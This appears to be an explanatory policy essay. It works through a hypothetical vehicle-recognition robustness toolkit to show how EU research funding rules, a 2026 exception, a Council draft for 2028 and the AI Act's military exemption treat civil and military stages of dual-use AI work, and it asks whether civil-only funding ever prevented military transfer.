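Suppose a university in Ghent, a start-up in Tallinn and a defence contractor in Toulouse want to build a toolkit to test the robustness of software that recognises vehicles. The toolkit adds fog, blur and misleading patterns to images and counts the resulting errors. The first of three planned stages, a general version tested on road traffic, will cost three million euros. The second, which adds thermal images and camouflage nets, will cost one million. In the third, the contractor wants to spend six million using the toolkit to develop and test a targeting pod.

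Under the 2021 rule, all three partners can apply to Horizon Europe for the first stage. They may include thermal images if the aim is civil, such as helping fire engines avoid parked cars in thick smoke, but they must leave the camouflage nets out of this stage. When the project ends, each partner owns the results it created and can normally get access to the others it needs on fair terms. The contractor then pays for the second and third stages itself, or applies to the European Defence Fund or a defence ministry for funding.

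The 2026 exception changes nothing for the consortium, but the start-up can now apply to the Accelerator alone with a product for both carmakers and armies, and can mention camouflage in its application. A grant of 2.5 million euros would cover the second stage and half of the first. The start-up has to keep developing the civil version, and the contractor can buy the finished product.

Under the Council's draft, the three partners could combine the first two stages in one project and apply under a dual-use call. The university would work with military images from the start, and might have to accept secrecy and restrictions on foreign colleagues. The targeting pod would still belong in the separate defence programme.

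| Stage | Cost | 2021 rule | 2026 exception | Council draft for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General toolkit | €3m | Horizon Europe, all partners | The same, or the Accelerator for the start-up | Horizon Europe, all partners |
| Thermal pictures and camouflage | €1m | Defence fund, ministry or contractor | The same, or the Accelerator for the start-up | Horizon Europe, through a dual-use call |
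| Targeting pod | €6m | Defence fund, ministry or contractor | The same | Defence programme, ministry or contractor |

In each case the contractor can end up with the same toolkit and pod. For the consortium, the draft moves one million of the ten million euros from defence to civil funding. It could also save the contractor the time a second application now takes, perhaps a year, and it introduces the military problem to the university from the start.

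### The AI Act and systems with both uses

The toolkit's customers also have to consider the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sets safety requirements for AI systems. The act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company.

For a vehicle recogniser, this leads to different results depending on who uses it:

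- If the contractor sells it only to armed forces, the act does not apply.
- If an army buys a recogniser made for civil drones, its military use is exempt, but the maker must still comply for the civil market.
- If the police later borrow the army's version to search for stolen cars, that use falls under the act, and the police have to make sure the system complies.
- If the contractor sells one version to both armies and airports, the act applies to that version.

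Horizon Europe's civil rule excludes projects aimed at both civil and military markets from its research grants, because their focus isn't exclusively civil. A product made for both markets is still covered by the AI Act, since the Act's military exemption applies only to products with an exclusively military purpose.

The act's requirements depend on how a system is used. High-risk systems must have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which is one reason companies want toolkits like this one and joined projects such as CSIA. A contractor that sells the same version of such a system to civil and military customers has to produce evidence that it meets these requirements, and its military customer can ask to see that evidence. The contractor can avoid this work for the military product by making a separate version, but it then has to pay for two products and still pass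 the military customer's own tests.

Companies have less reason to make separate civil and military versions of a language model, because training a second one is so expensive. The EU AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to document them, and the makers of the most capable ones to run adversarial tests and reduce serious risks. A company that sells the same model to insurers and to an army must meet these requirements to sell to the insurers, so the army also gets a model that meets them, even though the act doesn't regulate military use.

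### Whether the separation prevented transfer

The civil rule could have prevented transfer either by withholding the money needed to adapt a civil result for military use or by keeping researchers from producing anything an army would want.

Officials who want to end the separation suggest that money was lacking. The White Paper says that promising dual-use results often fail to reach the market, partly because of a shortage of first customers. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) describes a forthcoming study for Parliament that finds a similar gap and recommends giving dual-use technologies priority in the next budget. But Nadine Whelpton, who co-wrote the study, says the main barrier is a lack of risk capital for growing companies. Her examples include biotechnology firms that move to the United States or China to expand. The shortage also affects civil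 products, so a rule against military research can't be its main cause.

The size of the company matters more. In the toolkit example, the adaptation costs one million euros, a tiny part of Thales's research budget. A firm that large would be unlikely to abandon a useful military product because Horizon Europe wouldn't fund the adaptation, but a start-up with 15 employees might. If the rule stopped any transfers, they were probably by small companies, which were also the first to get an exception.

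The second route is less likely for safety methods because they need little change. A toolkit that measures errors in fog is useful to an army even if nobody on the project considered military use. France offers a rough comparison. It announced no civil-only condition for Confiance.ai, and there is still no public record of any of the programme's components being used in a weapon. One programme is not conclusive, but it gives no sign that dropping the condition leads to a rapid increase in military products.

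For large contractors, the separation mostly determined who paid for each stage, but it affected researchers more. During a project, the rule kept out military test data and the associated secrecy, and it let a doctoral student accept a Horizon Europe post knowing that the work itself would be civil. Under the Council's draft, a student could still avoid the calls reserved for dual-use technology. In an open call, they would have to read the proposal and ask the partners what they planned to do to find out whether the work was civil.
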